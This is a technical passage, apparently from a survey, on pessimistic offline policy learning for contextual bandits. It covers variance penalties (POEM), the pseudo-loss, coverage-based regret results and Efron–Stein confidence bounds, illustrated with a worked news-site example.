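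Covering an infinite class makes the constants much larger. For the news site's three policies, N is at most 3 and Q is about 6.4. With M = 20 the last term alone is 1.9, although no policy's risk can exceed 0 or fall below −1. The bound therefore gives no information about any of the three. But the last term is the same for every policy, so it has no effect on their ranking. Swaminathan and Joachims dropped it, folded the remaining constants into a single number λ, and trained policies to minimise

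R̂_M(π) + λ · √( s² / n )

With λ = 0, this is plain IPS training. On the site's log without clipping, the objective selects C when λ is below 0.54, B between 0.54 and 1.61, and A above 1.61. The empirical Bernstein bound for three policies corresponds to λ = 3.1, and the 2015 theorem to λ = 10.7. A weaker penalty than the theory requires would have led to the best choice here, but the site could not have known this, since finding the right interval requires knowing the true click rates.

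The variance penalty can also be interpreted as protection against an adversary who reweights the logged records, within a limited distance of equal weights, to make a policy look as bad as possible. Training against this adversary is called distributionally robust optimisation. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) credits Faury and colleagues (2020) with showing that the two approaches are equivalent when the chi-squared divergence measures the distance. A larger λ corresponds to a larger permitted distance.

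### Why the costs must not be positive

The last step of the proof fails if losses are positive, because the objective then becomes a lower bound on risk. As described earlier, a policy that avoids every logged action then gets a perfect score.

When costs are non-negative, a policy that never chooses the logged action in any logged context gets an estimated cost of zero, the best possible score. The variance penalty does not correct this, because the policy's weighted costs are all zero and so is their sample variance. Rescaling the costs to [−1, 0] makes zero the worst score, which amounts to assuming the worst about unexplored actions. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) call this assumption very conservative in *Batch Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback through Counterfactual Risk Minimization* and hope that later work can relax it.

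Rescaling doesn't remove the problem if λ is too large. When the penalty outweighs the estimated benefit of every policy that uses the data, the policy that avoids the data again has the best score, zero. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore suggest keeping λ low enough that π0 has a negative objective. On the news site's log that limit is about 32, far above the useful range. M can also be too small. If it caps every weight, all policies receive the same estimate.

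### POEM and its majorisation step

POEM (Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models) is the algorithm that carries out this training. Its policies choose action y in context x with probability proportional to exp(w · φ(x,y)), where φ is a list of features and w is the list of parameters to learn. Swaminathan and Joachims designed it for actions with many parts, such as the set of topic labels to attach to a document. With q possible labels, normalising the probabilities requires a sum over 2^q label sets, but in their model this sum factorises into a product of q simple terms, so the probabilities remain quick to compute.

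The variance term makes training slow. Stochastic gradient descent updates w after a few records at a time, which requires an objective that is a sum over records. A standard deviation is not such a sum, since each record's contribution depends on the average of all the others. POEM replaces it with an upper bound that is. If s₀ is the standard deviation under the current policy, then for any other policy

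s ≤ s₀/2 + s² / (2 s₀)

The two sides are equal when s = s₀. The bound removes the square root, but s² still contains the negative square of the average loss, which is also concave. POEM therefore replaces that term with its tangent line at the current policy, leaving a weighted sum of the records' losses and their squares, plus a constant.

At the start of each pass through the log, POEM uses the current policy to compute the coefficients of an upper bound on the true objective. It then runs ordinary stochastic gradient descent on this bound and repeats. Because the bound equals the objective at the starting policy, any policy that lowers the bound also lowers the objective. Minimising the bound exactly at each pass converges to a local optimum, which may not be the best policy in the class.

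The effect on a single record is easy to see by writing out the gradient. Let uᵢ be the record's clipped, weighted cost and ū₀ the average. Compared with plain IPS, POEM multiplies the record's influence by approximately

1 + (λ/√n) · (uᵢ − ū₀) / s₀

A click with a very large weight has a loss far below the average, so its influence shrinks. For a policy close to "always C" on the site's log, with λ = 1 and no clipping, each click on C has about 62 per cent of the influence it would have under IPS.

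On a dataset of 21,519 documents with 22 labels, a training run took 276 seconds with the stochastic version of POEM, 950 seconds with a version that processed the whole log at every step, and 49 seconds with stochastic IPS. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) still describes the pass over all the data as an obstacle at scale, and cites a variant by Wu and Wang that estimates the penalty from random samples of the log.

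### What the penalty gained in experiments

Swaminathan and Joachims tested POEM on four public datasets in which each item has several correct labels. They trained a simple classifier on 5 per cent of the training data and used it as π0. In each of four passes through the training items, π0 sampled a label set for every item, and the log recorded only how many labels were wrong. The table shows the average number of wrong labels per test item over ten runs. The batch versions process the whole log at every step.

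| Method | Scene (6 labels) | Yeast (14) | TMC (22) | LYRL (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 1.543 | 5.547 | 3.445 | 1.463 |
| IPS, batch | 1.193 | 4.635 | 2.808 | 0.921 |
| POEM, batch | 1.168 | 4.480 | 2.197 | 0.918 |
| IPS, stochastic | 1.519 | 4.614 | 3.023 | 1.118 |
| POEM, stochastic | 1.143 | 4.517 | 2.522 | 0.996 |
| Classifier trained on all correct labels | 0.659 | 2.822 | 1.189 | 0.222 |

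POEM beat IPS in all eight comparisons, each at the 5 per cent significance level, but the size of the gain varied widely. On TMC, the batch version of IPS removed 0.64 errors per item and the penalty removed another 0.61. On LYRL, the penalty removed 0.003. In the batch versions, the relative gain rose with the number of possible label sets, which ranged from 16 on LYRL to about four million on TMC. That fits the idea that the penalty matters most when the log covers few of the actions, but the stochastic versions don't follow the same order. On LYRL, switching IPS from a stochastic to a batch optimiser helped more than adding the penalty did.

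The learned policies often did even better when they always chose their most probable label set instead of drawing one at random. On Yeast, this lowered POEM's error from 4.517 to 4.065. The bound for the randomised policy doesn't apply to the deterministic one, which can have much larger weights.

A further test made π0 nearly deterministic by multiplying its parameters by up to 32. As long as some randomness remained, POEM found a better policy than π0 on LYRL. At multipliers of 16 and above, it only matched a policy that always takes π0's most probable action. Swaminathan and Joachims interpreted this as robustness because training on an almost uninformative log did no harm. The test included no IPS policy, however, so it doesn't show whether the penalty was responsible. With costs between −1 and 0, a policy can lower its IPS estimate only by giving probability to logged actions, so even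 plain IPS training favours imitating such a log.

When a log is this uninformative, collecting new data helps more than changing the objective. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses a similar penalty in repeated rounds, each time training a policy to minimise its estimated risk plus a clipped variance penalty and then using that policy to collect more data.

The longer paper by Swaminathan and Joachims adds a pilot at Bloomberg, the financial data company. The system tried to choose the best answer to each query from a pool of candidates, or gave none, and users marked answers with a thumbs up or down. From about 4,000 logged decisions, POEM learned a policy with feedback more than 30 per cent better than the existing system's, while IPS learned one that was 3.5 per cent worse. Both figures are IPS estimates from a test log of about 500 decisions, and the paper reports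 no live trial. The contrast is encouraging, but the test log is too small to show how large the real gain was.

### A trained policy without a certificate

None of these policies came with a guaranteed bound on its risk. The objective omits the theorem's range term, λ is tuned and no longer corresponds to a failure rate, and M came from the training log, although the theorem requires it to be fixed. In *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism*, Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins (2023) give two reasons for not minimising the bound itself: it may be too loose, and the complexity of the policy class may be unknown.

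Swaminathan and Joachims set aside a quarter of the log and chose λ by the unclipped IPS estimate on that part. The last step therefore ranks policies by point estimates, which the procedure was meant to avoid. If the news site set aside 250 visits, it would expect one click on C among them. About one such log in four would contain two or more, which puts the estimate for "always C" at 0.80 or higher. The site would then prefer a λ small enough to select C. The four benchmark datasets had much larger validation logs, and POEM did well on test data despite this weakness.

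A company that wants to certify a finished policy can compute a lower bound on its performance using data not used for training or tuning, as in the procedure of Thomas and colleagues. Later PAC-Bayesian methods, covered below, train on a bound that remains valid for the policy they return. One of the first, *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (London and Sandler, 2018), replaces the variance penalty with an easier-to-compute penalty on the distance from π0's parameters.

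### A penalty that a classification solver can minimise

POEM needs policies whose probabilities change smoothly with their parameters. That rules out a common and fast design, in which a regression model predicts the cost of each action and the policy takes the action with the lowest prediction. Wang and colleagues removed this restriction by replacing the variance term with a quantity they call the pseudo-loss:

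PL(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) / π0(a|xᵢ)

Training minimises the IPS estimate of risk plus β · PL(π), where β sets the strength of the penalty. The inner sum covers every action available in each context, including those π0 did not take that time. For the news site, the pseudo-loss is 1.11 for "always A", 11.1 for "always B" and 100 for "always C". "Always B" minimises the objective when β is between about 0.0011 and 0.01.

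This is still a form of pessimism, because the pseudo-loss is an upper limit on the variance. A weighted cost has a variance of at most the average of Σₐ π²/π0, and since no probability exceeds 1, replacing π² with π can only increase the sum. A square root would remain in the bound, but for any positive β and k,

√( k · PL ) ≤ β · PL + k / (4β)

The last term is the same for all policies, so training can ignore it. Wang and colleagues proved that, for all policies in a finite class at once, the risk is at most the IPS estimate plus β · PL(π) plus terms that don't depend on π. Their regret guarantee is weaker than the one for the empirical Bernstein penalty, because the pseudo-loss overstates the variance.

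In exchange, the whole objective is linear in the policy's probabilities. It becomes a table with one cost for each action in each logged context:

- for the action π0 took, the logged cost divided by its probability under π0, plus β divided by that probability
- for every other action, β divided by its probability under π0

If π0 showed article A and the visitor clicked, the cost entries for that visit with β = 0.003 are −1.108 for A, 0.033 for B and 0.3 for C. Finding the policy with the lowest total cost in such a table is cost-sensitive classification, a standard problem in supervised learning. Any existing solver can train the policy in a single call, with pessimism already included in the costs. The variance penalty doesn't fit in such a table, because the cost of choosing an action in one context would depend on the choices in all the other contexts.

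For their main comparison, Wang and colleagues turned four classification datasets of a million examples each into simulated logs. They varied the size of the log, the number of actions, the type of cost and the behaviour policy. This gave 24 conditions per dataset, and they ran each one 50 times. They trained on half of each log and used the other half to choose hyperparameters such as β, comparing candidates by their empirical Bernstein bounds instead of their IPS estimates. They also shifted costs to [−1, 0], which had improved every method in their exploratory runs.

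The pseudo-loss lowered the true risk by a median of 11.7 per cent compared with training without pessimism, and it did better in 99.5 per cent of conditions. The empirical Bernstein penalty lowered the risk by a median of 19.1 per cent, but that figure covers only the configurations that could use it. A second experiment, with continuous actions such as prices, allows a fairer comparison. Where both methods applied, the median reductions were 15.8 per cent for the pseudo-loss and 25.2 per cent for the Bernstein penalty.

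The Bernstein penalty's optimiser was about 20 times slower. With each method in its best configuration, the pseudo-loss performed best in 26 per cent of the settings, partly because it could use the regression-based solver. Wang and colleagues recommend always using some form of pessimism, with the Bernstein penalty when computing time allows and the policy class supports it, and the pseudo-loss otherwise. They caution that simulated logs may not reflect production systems and that results were sensitive to the optimiser and the estimator.

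Their detailed results also show how much the pseudo-loss depends on the quality of π0. The penalty does not use the logged outcomes, and the policy that minimises it always takes π0's most probable action, which helps when π0 is good. The following figures are true risks multiplied by 100, for policies trained by gradient descent with IPS on a tenth of the available log. In both cases π0 followed a trained classifier but chose uniformly at random 10 per cent of the time.

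| Dataset | Good π0: no penalty | Good π0: pseudo-loss | Bad π0: no penalty | Bad π0: pseudo-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 45.5 | 31.6 | 43.7 | 42.2 |
| PenDigits | 26.4 | 22.0 | 26.3 | 23.6 |
| SatImage | 11.9 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 10.1 |
| JPVowel | 19.0 | 11.9 | 24.0 | 21.7 |

The penalty helped less on all four datasets when π0 was bad, and on Letter the reduction in risk fell from 31 per cent to 3 per cent. The bad π0 came from a classifier trained to predict the highest-cost action, so the penalty pulled the new policy towards the worst actions. The penalty still helped on average because the logged costs counteracted that pull and tuning could choose a small β.

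## Why choosing by the worst case works, and when it fails, 2020–2022

POEM and the pseudo-loss steer training away from policies with uncertain estimates. Such policies may still be good, and the experiments above do not show why avoiding them should lead to better choices. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups worked out when it does, and their central result has a short proof. Most of them studied reinforcement learning, in which actions affect later contexts, and treated bandits as the one-step case.

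### Splitting the regret

Let V̂(π) be the estimate of a policy's value and b(π) the margin for error, both computed from the log, so that the lower bound is LB(π) = V̂(π) − b(π). Write π* for the best candidate and π̂ for the one with the highest lower bound. Adding and subtracting their lower bounds splits the regret of π̂ into three terms:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [ V(π*) − LB(π*) ] + [ LB(π*) − LB(π̂) ] + [ LB(π̂) − V(π̂) ]

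- V(π*) − LB(π*) is the bound's error on the best policy, meaning how far the bound falls below the true value.
- LB(π*) − LB(π̂) is zero or negative, because no candidate has a higher lower bound than π̂.
- LB(π̂) − V(π̂) is zero or negative whenever the bound for π̂ holds.

The regret is therefore at most the gap between the best policy's true value and its lower bound. If V̂(π*) is also within b(π*) of the true value, that gap is at most 2b(π*). Because the log determines which candidate becomes π̂, the bounds must hold for all candidates at once. Arguments using the union bound and the covering number guarantee this.

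The argument also works with any other candidate π in place of π*, since V(π̂) ≥ LB(π̂) ≥ LB(π). If the log covers the best policy poorly but covers another policy that is almost as good well, the regret is still small. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) describe the inequality as folklore in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and note that proofs for optimistic online algorithms use the same logic.

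A greedy rule picks the policy with the highest point estimate. Its regret splits in the same way, with V̂ in place of LB, so the last term becomes V̂(π̂) − V(π̂), the amount by which the estimate overstates the chosen policy's value. This term can be positive. The table shows both splits for the news site's log of 1,000 visits, using the empirical Bernstein bounds. Article B is the best choice.

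| Rule | Choice | Error on B | Score of B minus score of choice | Overstatement of choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest lower bound | A | 0.35 | −0.20 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Highest estimate | C | −0.02 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The greedy rule's whole loss comes from overstating C. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this source of loss "spurious correlation", because the same log determines both which policy is chosen and how wrong its estimate is. This is the optimiser's curse again, so a guarantee for the greedy rule needs a margin wide enough to cover the error of the worst-estimated policy in the class. If π0 had shown C once in a million visits instead of once in a hundred, that margin would have been far wider, while the pessimistic rule's guarantee would have stayed about the same.

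The pessimistic guarantee does not give the site a certificate, because the site cannot compute the figure of 0.35 without knowing that B is the best article and is worth 0.58.

### Overestimates do more harm than underestimates

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a version of the result for any score that a system might use to choose among policies:

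regret ≤ min over π of { [ V(π*) − V(π) ] + [ V(π) − score(π) ] } + max over π of [ score(π) − V(π) ]

The minimum is small if there is at least one good policy that the score does not badly underestimate, but the maximum is small only if the score does not badly overestimate any policy. Subtracting a margin from every estimate increases underestimation, which matters for only one good policy, but reduces overestimation, which matters for every policy.

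They also considered subtracting only a fraction α of the margin. The limit on regret then becomes

min over π of { V(π*) − V(π) + (1 + α) · b(π) } + (1 − α) · max over π of b(π)

For the news site, this limit is about 2.1 for the greedy rule (α = 0) and 0.21 for full pessimism (α = 1). Regret cannot exceed 1, so the greedy rule's limit guarantees nothing. Full pessimism always gives the lowest limit, but Buckman and colleagues expect the best α to lie between 0 and 1. In the news site's log, for example, the variance penalty selected B only when the penalty was set to between about a sixth and a half of the strength required by the theory.

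A loose guarantee doesn't prove that the greedy rule performs badly, but Buckman and colleagues argue that it does on most real tasks. They reason that bad policies usually far outnumber good ones and a typical log covers few policies well, so the policy whose estimate is most inflated by chance is probably a bad one. This is a plausible generalisation, not a theorem.

The experiments tested the pessimistic method on sequences of decisions. One used 2,000 steps collected in a small gridworld by policies ranging from random to optimal. The greedy method did well on random data and poorly on data from near-optimal policies, while imitating the behaviour policy did the opposite. The pessimistic method did well on both. In four simplified Atari games with 500,000 logged steps each, pessimism again matched imitation when the data came from a near-optimal policy and outperformed it when the data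 were more varied.

The exception was the game Freeway, where the pessimistic method barely improved on imitation, although the greedy method was nearly optimal on data of intermediate randomness. The type of penalty may be responsible. Buckman and colleagues had no usable measure of uncertainty for neural networks, so they penalised distance from the behaviour policy. That penalty doesn't shrink as the log grows, and they showed that it can prevent a method from finding the best policy even with unlimited data.

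### Coverage of one policy and of all policies

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) made the condition for success precise in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. For a policy π, let κ(π) be the smallest number such that no context-action pair occurs more than κ(π) times as often under π as in the log. If contexts have the same distribution as in the log, κ(π) is the policy's largest importance weight.

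Single-policy coverage means that κ(π*) is moderate. All-policy coverage means that κ(π) is moderate for every policy in the class, including the bad ones. The pessimistic rule needs only the single-policy condition. In a bandit without contexts, its expected regret over n logged rounds is at most of order

√( κ(π*) · ln(2nm) / n )

where m is the number of actions. The other actions enter only through the logarithm.

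The greedy rule can fail even when the log covers the best action very well. Suppose the best action always gives a reward of 1/2, and each of the others gives 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. If ten of the others appear in the log once each, at least one of them has a reward of 1 in 94 per cent of logs. Its observed average is then 1, so the greedy rule chooses it over the best action, even if the best action has thousands of observations. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that for any log length of at least 500 rounds, there is a problem in which π0 takes the best action at least 91 per cent of the time and the greedy rule's expected regret is still almost 0.3.

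Single-policy coverage is a much weaker requirement than all-policy coverage, but an analyst can't verify it from the log. The news site can calculate κ for each of its three policies but can't tell which value is κ(π*).

### What the lower bounds prove

Jin, Yang and Wang analyzed an algorithm of theirs that subtracts a margin from the estimated long-run value of each action. Its regret is at most twice the total margin along the path the best policy takes. In a bandit without contexts, that total is proportional to 1/√N*, where N* is the number of times the best action appears in the log. They also asked whether any other method could do better, and proved that for every algorithm there is some problem where the expected ratio of its regret to 1/√N* is at least a fixed constant.

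The proof uses two problems that differ only in which of two actions is better. In a simple version, π0 took each action 100 times, and one action succeeds with probability 0.50 and the other with probability 0.55. The data from the two problems look so similar that any rule will choose the worse action in at least about 24 per cent of logs from one of them. More data would distinguish this pair, but a pair with closer success rates would then be as hard to tell apart, so no algorithm can eliminate the error caused by uncertainty about the best action.

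This makes the pessimistic algorithm minimax optimal, meaning its regret in the worst problem is as low as any algorithm can achieve, up to factors that depend on the length of the sequence and the number of features. The proof does not show that pessimism beats other rules on a given log. In the simple version above, the two actions have equal counts and therefore equal margins, so the pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules all make the same choice.

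### Large policy classes and unbounded weights

These results cover tables of actions and linear models of rewards. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument to large classes of deterministic policies, with no model of the rewards. "Overlap" is the usual term in causal inference for coverage, which earlier guarantees required for every action in every context.

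The main obstacle was the margin in the empirical Bernstein bound, which includes the largest possible importance weight, and that weight may have no useful upper limit. Clipping caps the weights, but the resulting bias adds to the bound's error on the best policy, so the regret may no longer depend only on how well the logged data cover that policy.

Jin, Ren and colleagues avoided clipping with a generalised Bernstein inequality, which relies on a fact about random signs. If you multiply each number in a fixed list by +1 or −1 at random and add up the results, then with probability at least 1 − δ the total is no more than √(2 ln(1/δ)) times the square root of the sum of the numbers' squares. This holds however large the individual numbers are. A large weight that increases the possible error also increases the sum of squares, and therefore the bound.

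With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the class satisfies

|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ β · D(π)

where D(π) is the largest of three quantities, each of which uses only the known probabilities under π0 and the logged contexts and actions:

- (1/n) · √( Σᵢ 1{aᵢ = π(xᵢ)} / π0(aᵢ|xᵢ)² ), based on the rounds where π0 took the action that π would take
- (1/n) · √( Σᵢ 1 / π0(π(xᵢ)|xᵢ) ), based on all logged contexts
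- (1/n) · ( Σᵢ 1 / π0(π(xᵢ)|xᵢ)³ )^(1/4), a correction that is usually smaller

The quantity based on all logged contexts equals √(PL(π)/n), where PL is the pseudo-loss of Wang and colleagues. The factor β grows with the richness of the policy class, which Jin, Ren and colleagues measure by its Natarajan dimension d. This is the largest number of contexts that can each be assigned two different actions so that, for every way of picking one of the two in each context, some policy in the class makes exactly those picks.

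They used the three-term argument to show that regret is at most 2β · D(π*). If π0 takes the best policy's action with probability at least p* in every context, this bound is of order √( d / (p* n) ), up to logarithmic factors. The corresponding bound for greedy learning replaces p* with the lowest probability of any action. For the news site, that probability is 0.01, while p* is 0.09, so the greedy bound on regret is three times as large. They also proved that no method can guarantee an expected regret below 0.12 · √( d / (p* n) ) in every problem with this p*.

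The result shows how regret shrinks with more data, but its constants are far too large for practical use. For the news site's three policies, d is 1 and β is about 55 with δ = 0.05. The margin for "always A" is about 1.8 after 1,000 visits, although no value can exceed 1. The limit 2β · D(π*) falls below 1 only after about 180,000 visits. In practice, Jin, Ren and colleagues choose β by cross-validation, which compares the resulting policies by their point estimates, and the tuned policy has no certificate, as with POEM.

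The inequality also holds when π0 changes during logging. Such logs are common, since any site that runs an online bandit algorithm shows an action less and less often once it looks bad. Guarantees for greedy learning require the probability of every action to fall slowly, while the pessimistic guarantee requires this only for the actions of the best policy. Sakhi and colleagues later proved a regret bound for logarithmic smoothing that also depends on the best policy.

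### Optimistic and greedy rules are minimax optimal too

Xiao and colleagues challenged the claim that minimax optimality favours pessimism. They studied bandits without contexts, in which the log contains nᵢ observations of arm i, the usual word for an action in this setting. Each rule in their family picks the arm with the highest index:

index of arm i = observed average + c / √nᵢ

A negative c gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive c gives an optimistic one. All of these rules are provably minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, as long as c is between −√(2 ln(k/δ)) and +√(2 ln(k/δ)) for k arms. In the worst problem, each rule's regret is of order 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of observations of the least-observed arm.

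This result is compatible with the proof that greedy rules fail where pessimism succeeds, because the two take the worst case over different sets of problems. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of observations of each arm and let any arm be the best, including the one with the fewest. No rule can do well when that arm is best, so comparing worst cases doesn't reveal the differences between rules. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems in which the log covers the best action to a given degree. Pessimism has an advantage on these problems because its guarantee depends on this coverage. The dispute is therefore about whether logs tend to cover good policies well, which neither proof can settle.

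Online bandit algorithms can be nearly optimal on every individual problem in a certain long-run sense, but Xiao and colleagues proved that no rule can achieve this from a fixed log. With two arms, a rule that slightly favours arm 1 does very well when arm 1 is better and less well when arm 2 is better. A rule that slightly favours arm 2 does the reverse. Both are minimax optimal, but no single rule can match the first when arm 1 is better and the second when arm 2 is better. The ratio between a rule's regret and the best achievable regret can grow without limit as the log gets longer.

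Even a large ratio may matter little, because the regrets it compares can be tiny. With 100 observations of each arm, the two arms in the proof have average rewards of 1 and 0, and even a rule that is neither optimistic nor pessimistic picks the wrong one with probability below one in a trillion. In practice, the differences between the rules matter when the log contains few observations of some arms.

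### When the log covers only bad actions

Xiao and colleagues compared upper limits on the regret of the pessimistic, optimistic and greedy rules to find out when each does well. The pessimistic rule needs at least one good arm with many observations in the log. The optimistic rule needs a good arm for which every worse arm has many observations. The limit for the greedy rule is small only when both conditions hold.

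Optimism therefore does better than pessimism when π0 has taken the bad actions many times and the good ones rarely. Suppose a site has shown nine weak articles 10,000 times each and a strong tenth article only twice. The pessimistic rule picks the best of the weak articles, because the lower bound for the tenth is very low. The optimistic rule picks the tenth, because the logged data rule out a high click rate for the other nine. More data from the same π0 would barely help the pessimistic rule, since π0 would hardly ever show the tenth article.

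They confirmed both patterns in simulations with 100 arms, whose average rewards were evenly spaced from 1 down to 0. In the first two datasets, π0 took one arm 30 per cent of the time and spread its other choices evenly over the rest. That arm was the best in the first dataset and the tenth best in the second. Pessimism had the lowest regret in both. In the third dataset, π0 almost never took the best arm, and in the fourth it almost never took any of the ten best. It spread its choices evenly over the remaining arms. Optimism had the lowest regret in these two datasets. Each result is an average over 500 runs.

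Logs like the last two are probably unusual in companies, because someone has usually tried to make the running policy good. They can still occur when a system has been optimised for the wrong goal, or when a good option is new. Wang and colleagues found a milder form of the problem when they used a deliberately bad π0. The pessimistic penalty still helped, but by less.

### A partial defence of pessimism

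The conditions that favor pessimism are easier to meet than those that favor optimism. Suppose that a log contains very many observations of m arms, chosen at random from k, and one observation of each of the others. Xiao and colleagues showed that pessimism has a lower upper bound on regret than optimism unless the m well-observed arms are exactly the m worst. That exception occurs half the time when one of two arms is well observed, but only once in 252 cases when five of ten are.

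Because these are limits and not actual regrets, the researchers also ran simulations. For each number of arms, they sampled up to 10,000 problems, with a random half or quarter of the arms well observed. Choosing these arms at random makes coverage independent of quality, so the design doesn't assume a good π0. With two arms, each rule was better on half of the problems. As the number of arms grew, the share of problems on which pessimism beat both other rules quickly approached 1. But the simulations measured how often each rule won, not by how much, so they don't show which rule has the lowest average regret.

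In their other argument, they divide the regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value when the estimator already knows which arm is best. For the pessimistic rule, this ratio is at most a constant times √(ln n) on every problem, where n is the total number of observations. For the optimistic and greedy rules, the ratio can exceed any constant multiple of √(ln n).

This criterion comes close to assuming its conclusion. It divides regret by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value, which is essentially the term 2b(π*) from the regret proof, so it gives large regrets less weight exactly where pessimism has them. When the log barely covers the best arm, a poor choice counts for little, and so do the cases in which optimism wins. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result as a characterisation of when pessimism helps, namely when the log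 contains enough information to predict the best arm's value.

### Logs from near-expert policies

At the opposite extreme, π0 was already close to optimal, and an even simpler rule can beat pessimism. If there are no contexts and an analyst knows that π0 took the best action more than half the time, they can ignore the rewards and pick the most frequent action. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that this rule's regret falls exponentially with the length of the log, n, while their upper bound on pessimism's regret falls only as 1/√n. If π0 takes the best action 90 per cent of the time, the simpler rule's expected regret is below 0.0001 after 20 rounds.

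A stronger penalty would make the pessimistic rule behave more like picking the most frequent action, because with a very large margin the choice depends mainly on the counts. But it would also make the rule learn more slowly from logs in which the best action is less common. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no single strength is optimal in both situations. Picking the most frequent action fails completely if that action isn't the best. On the news site, it would select A however long the log became.

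With two or more contexts, the result changes in favour of pessimism. For S distinct contexts, the expected regret is at most of order

√( S · (κ(π*) − 1) / n ) + S / n

up to logarithmic factors, and no rule can do better in the worst case. If the log comes entirely from the best policy, κ(π*) is 1 and the square root disappears. The regret then falls as 1/n, the same rate that imitation achieves, and the analyst doesn't need to know that π0 was an expert. The remaining term reflects contexts in which the log never shows the best action.

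The difference arises partly because, in this set of problems, the mix of contexts can differ between the log and deployment. The log's few bad actions can then all fall in one rare context, where the most frequent action is no longer the best. The result also assumes few enough contexts that each recurs in the log. A site that describes every visitor with dozens of features doesn't meet this assumption, so it has to rely on results like those of Jin, Ren and colleagues for policy classes.

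### Caution as a principle and as a preference

Decision theory provides a justification for pessimism that doesn't depend on regret. In maxmin expected utility, a theory Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989, a person considers a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and chooses the option with the highest worst-case expected utility over that set. If the set contains every pattern of rewards consistent with the log, a policy's worst-case value is its lower bound, so the maxmin rule selects the policy with the highest lower bound.

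Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms must choose by the worst case. One axiom, certainty independence, requires that two options keep their ranking when each is mixed with the same sure outcome. Another, uncertainty aversion, requires that a person who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. Xiao and colleagues accept that a user with such preferences should be pessimistic, but note that this leaves open whether pessimism can be justified in terms of regret.

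The theorem shows that pessimism is coherent, but not that other rules are mistaken. The pessimism comes from the axiom of uncertainty aversion, and reversing that axiom leads to a rule that chooses by the best case. The theorem also doesn't determine the size of the set of distributions. A set with only one distribution gives ordinary expected utility, with no pessimism, and the axioms don't single out the set that corresponds to δ = 0.05.

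Whether the pessimistic rule makes a good choice depends largely on how one weighs possible losses against possible gains. Suppose one policy is certain to get 45 clicks per 100 visits, and the logged data only narrow another's result to between 40 and 90. The rule selects the first policy because 45 is higher than 40, giving up a possible gain of 45 clicks to avoid a possible loss of 5. A hospital might accept that trade if the loss meant serious harm, but a news site that could switch back the next day would have little reason to.

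Pessimism is easiest to justify when a company must promise a minimum level of performance before deployment. If the bounds hold for all candidates at once, the company can report a valid lower bound for its chosen policy however it makes the choice. Picking the policy with the highest lower bound lets it promise the most. This is true whether or not the log covers the best policy, although another policy may well perform better.

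## Bounds for very large importance weights, 2021–2024

A company can promise more when its lower bound is closer to the policy's true value. The empirical Bernstein bound can be far below that value for policies that differ a lot from π0, because its range term grows with the largest possible importance weight. Suppose a policy always shows article A except in one rare context, where it picks an article that π0 shows once in 100,000 visits. The largest weight is then 100,000, and with 1,000 visits and δ = 0.05, the range term is about 860, although no policy's value can exceed 1.

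Clipping the importance weights limits the range term but introduces bias. Three papers published between 2021 and 2024 give bounds that do not depend on the largest weight.

### Dividing by the total weight

Kuzborskij and colleagues built their bound on the self-normalised estimator. This estimator is a weighted average of the observed rewards, so a single record can distort it only in proportion to its share of the total weight.

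Their bound measures this distortion with a technique named after Efron and Stein. It replaces one record's action with a fresh draw from π0 in the same context and limits how far the estimate can move. If the old and new weights are W and W′, and the total weights before and after are Z and Z′, the estimate moves by at most W/Z + W′/Z′. Squaring this limit, averaging over the random draws and adding up the results for all records gives a variance measure G. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−x), for any x of at least 2,

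V(π) ≥ q · ( V̂_SN(π) − ε ) − √( x / (2n) ), where ε = √( 2 (G + Ḡ) ( x + ½ ln(1 + G/Ḡ) ) )

V̂_SN is the self-normalised estimate, and Ḡ is the average of G over all the actions π0 might have taken in the logged contexts. The factor q, which is at most 1, corrects for the estimator's bias. The last term accounts for randomness in the contexts.

G is closely related to the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. The effective sample size is roughly the number of direct observations of π that would be as informative as the log. For the news site's log of 1,000 visits, it is 900 for "always A", 90 for "always B" and 10 for "always C", the number of times π0 showed each article.

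Calculating G and q exactly can take time exponential in the number of actions. Kuzborskij and colleagues therefore estimate them by redrawing the actions for all the logged contexts many times and averaging the results. This requires π0's probabilities for every action in each context, not just the logged actions.

To test the bound, the researchers converted classification datasets into logs, with the labels as actions and a reward of 1 for the correct label. The behaviour policy was "faulty", meaning that for some labels it usually chose a particular wrong one. Each selection rule chose among an ideal policy and two policies trained on logged data. On synthetic data with five actions, the Efron–Stein bound picked the best policy in all ten trials at each of three log sizes. On eight real datasets, the policies it picked earned an average reward of 0.90 or 0.91, while those picked by doubly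 robust point estimates earned between 0.21 and 0.91. On two of the real datasets, every bound was uninformative at a failure rate of δ = 0.01, so the researchers raised δ to 0.05. Because they chose the new δ after seeing the bounds, its stated guarantee no longer holds.

The bound is also very conservative. In 100 simulated logs, it never exceeded the true value at any δ tested. This is because the formula gives a wide margin even when the target policy is π0 itself, where every weight is 1 and no correction is needed. In that case, with 1,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the Efron–Stein margin is about 0.30, compared with about 0.04 for Hoeffding's inequality.

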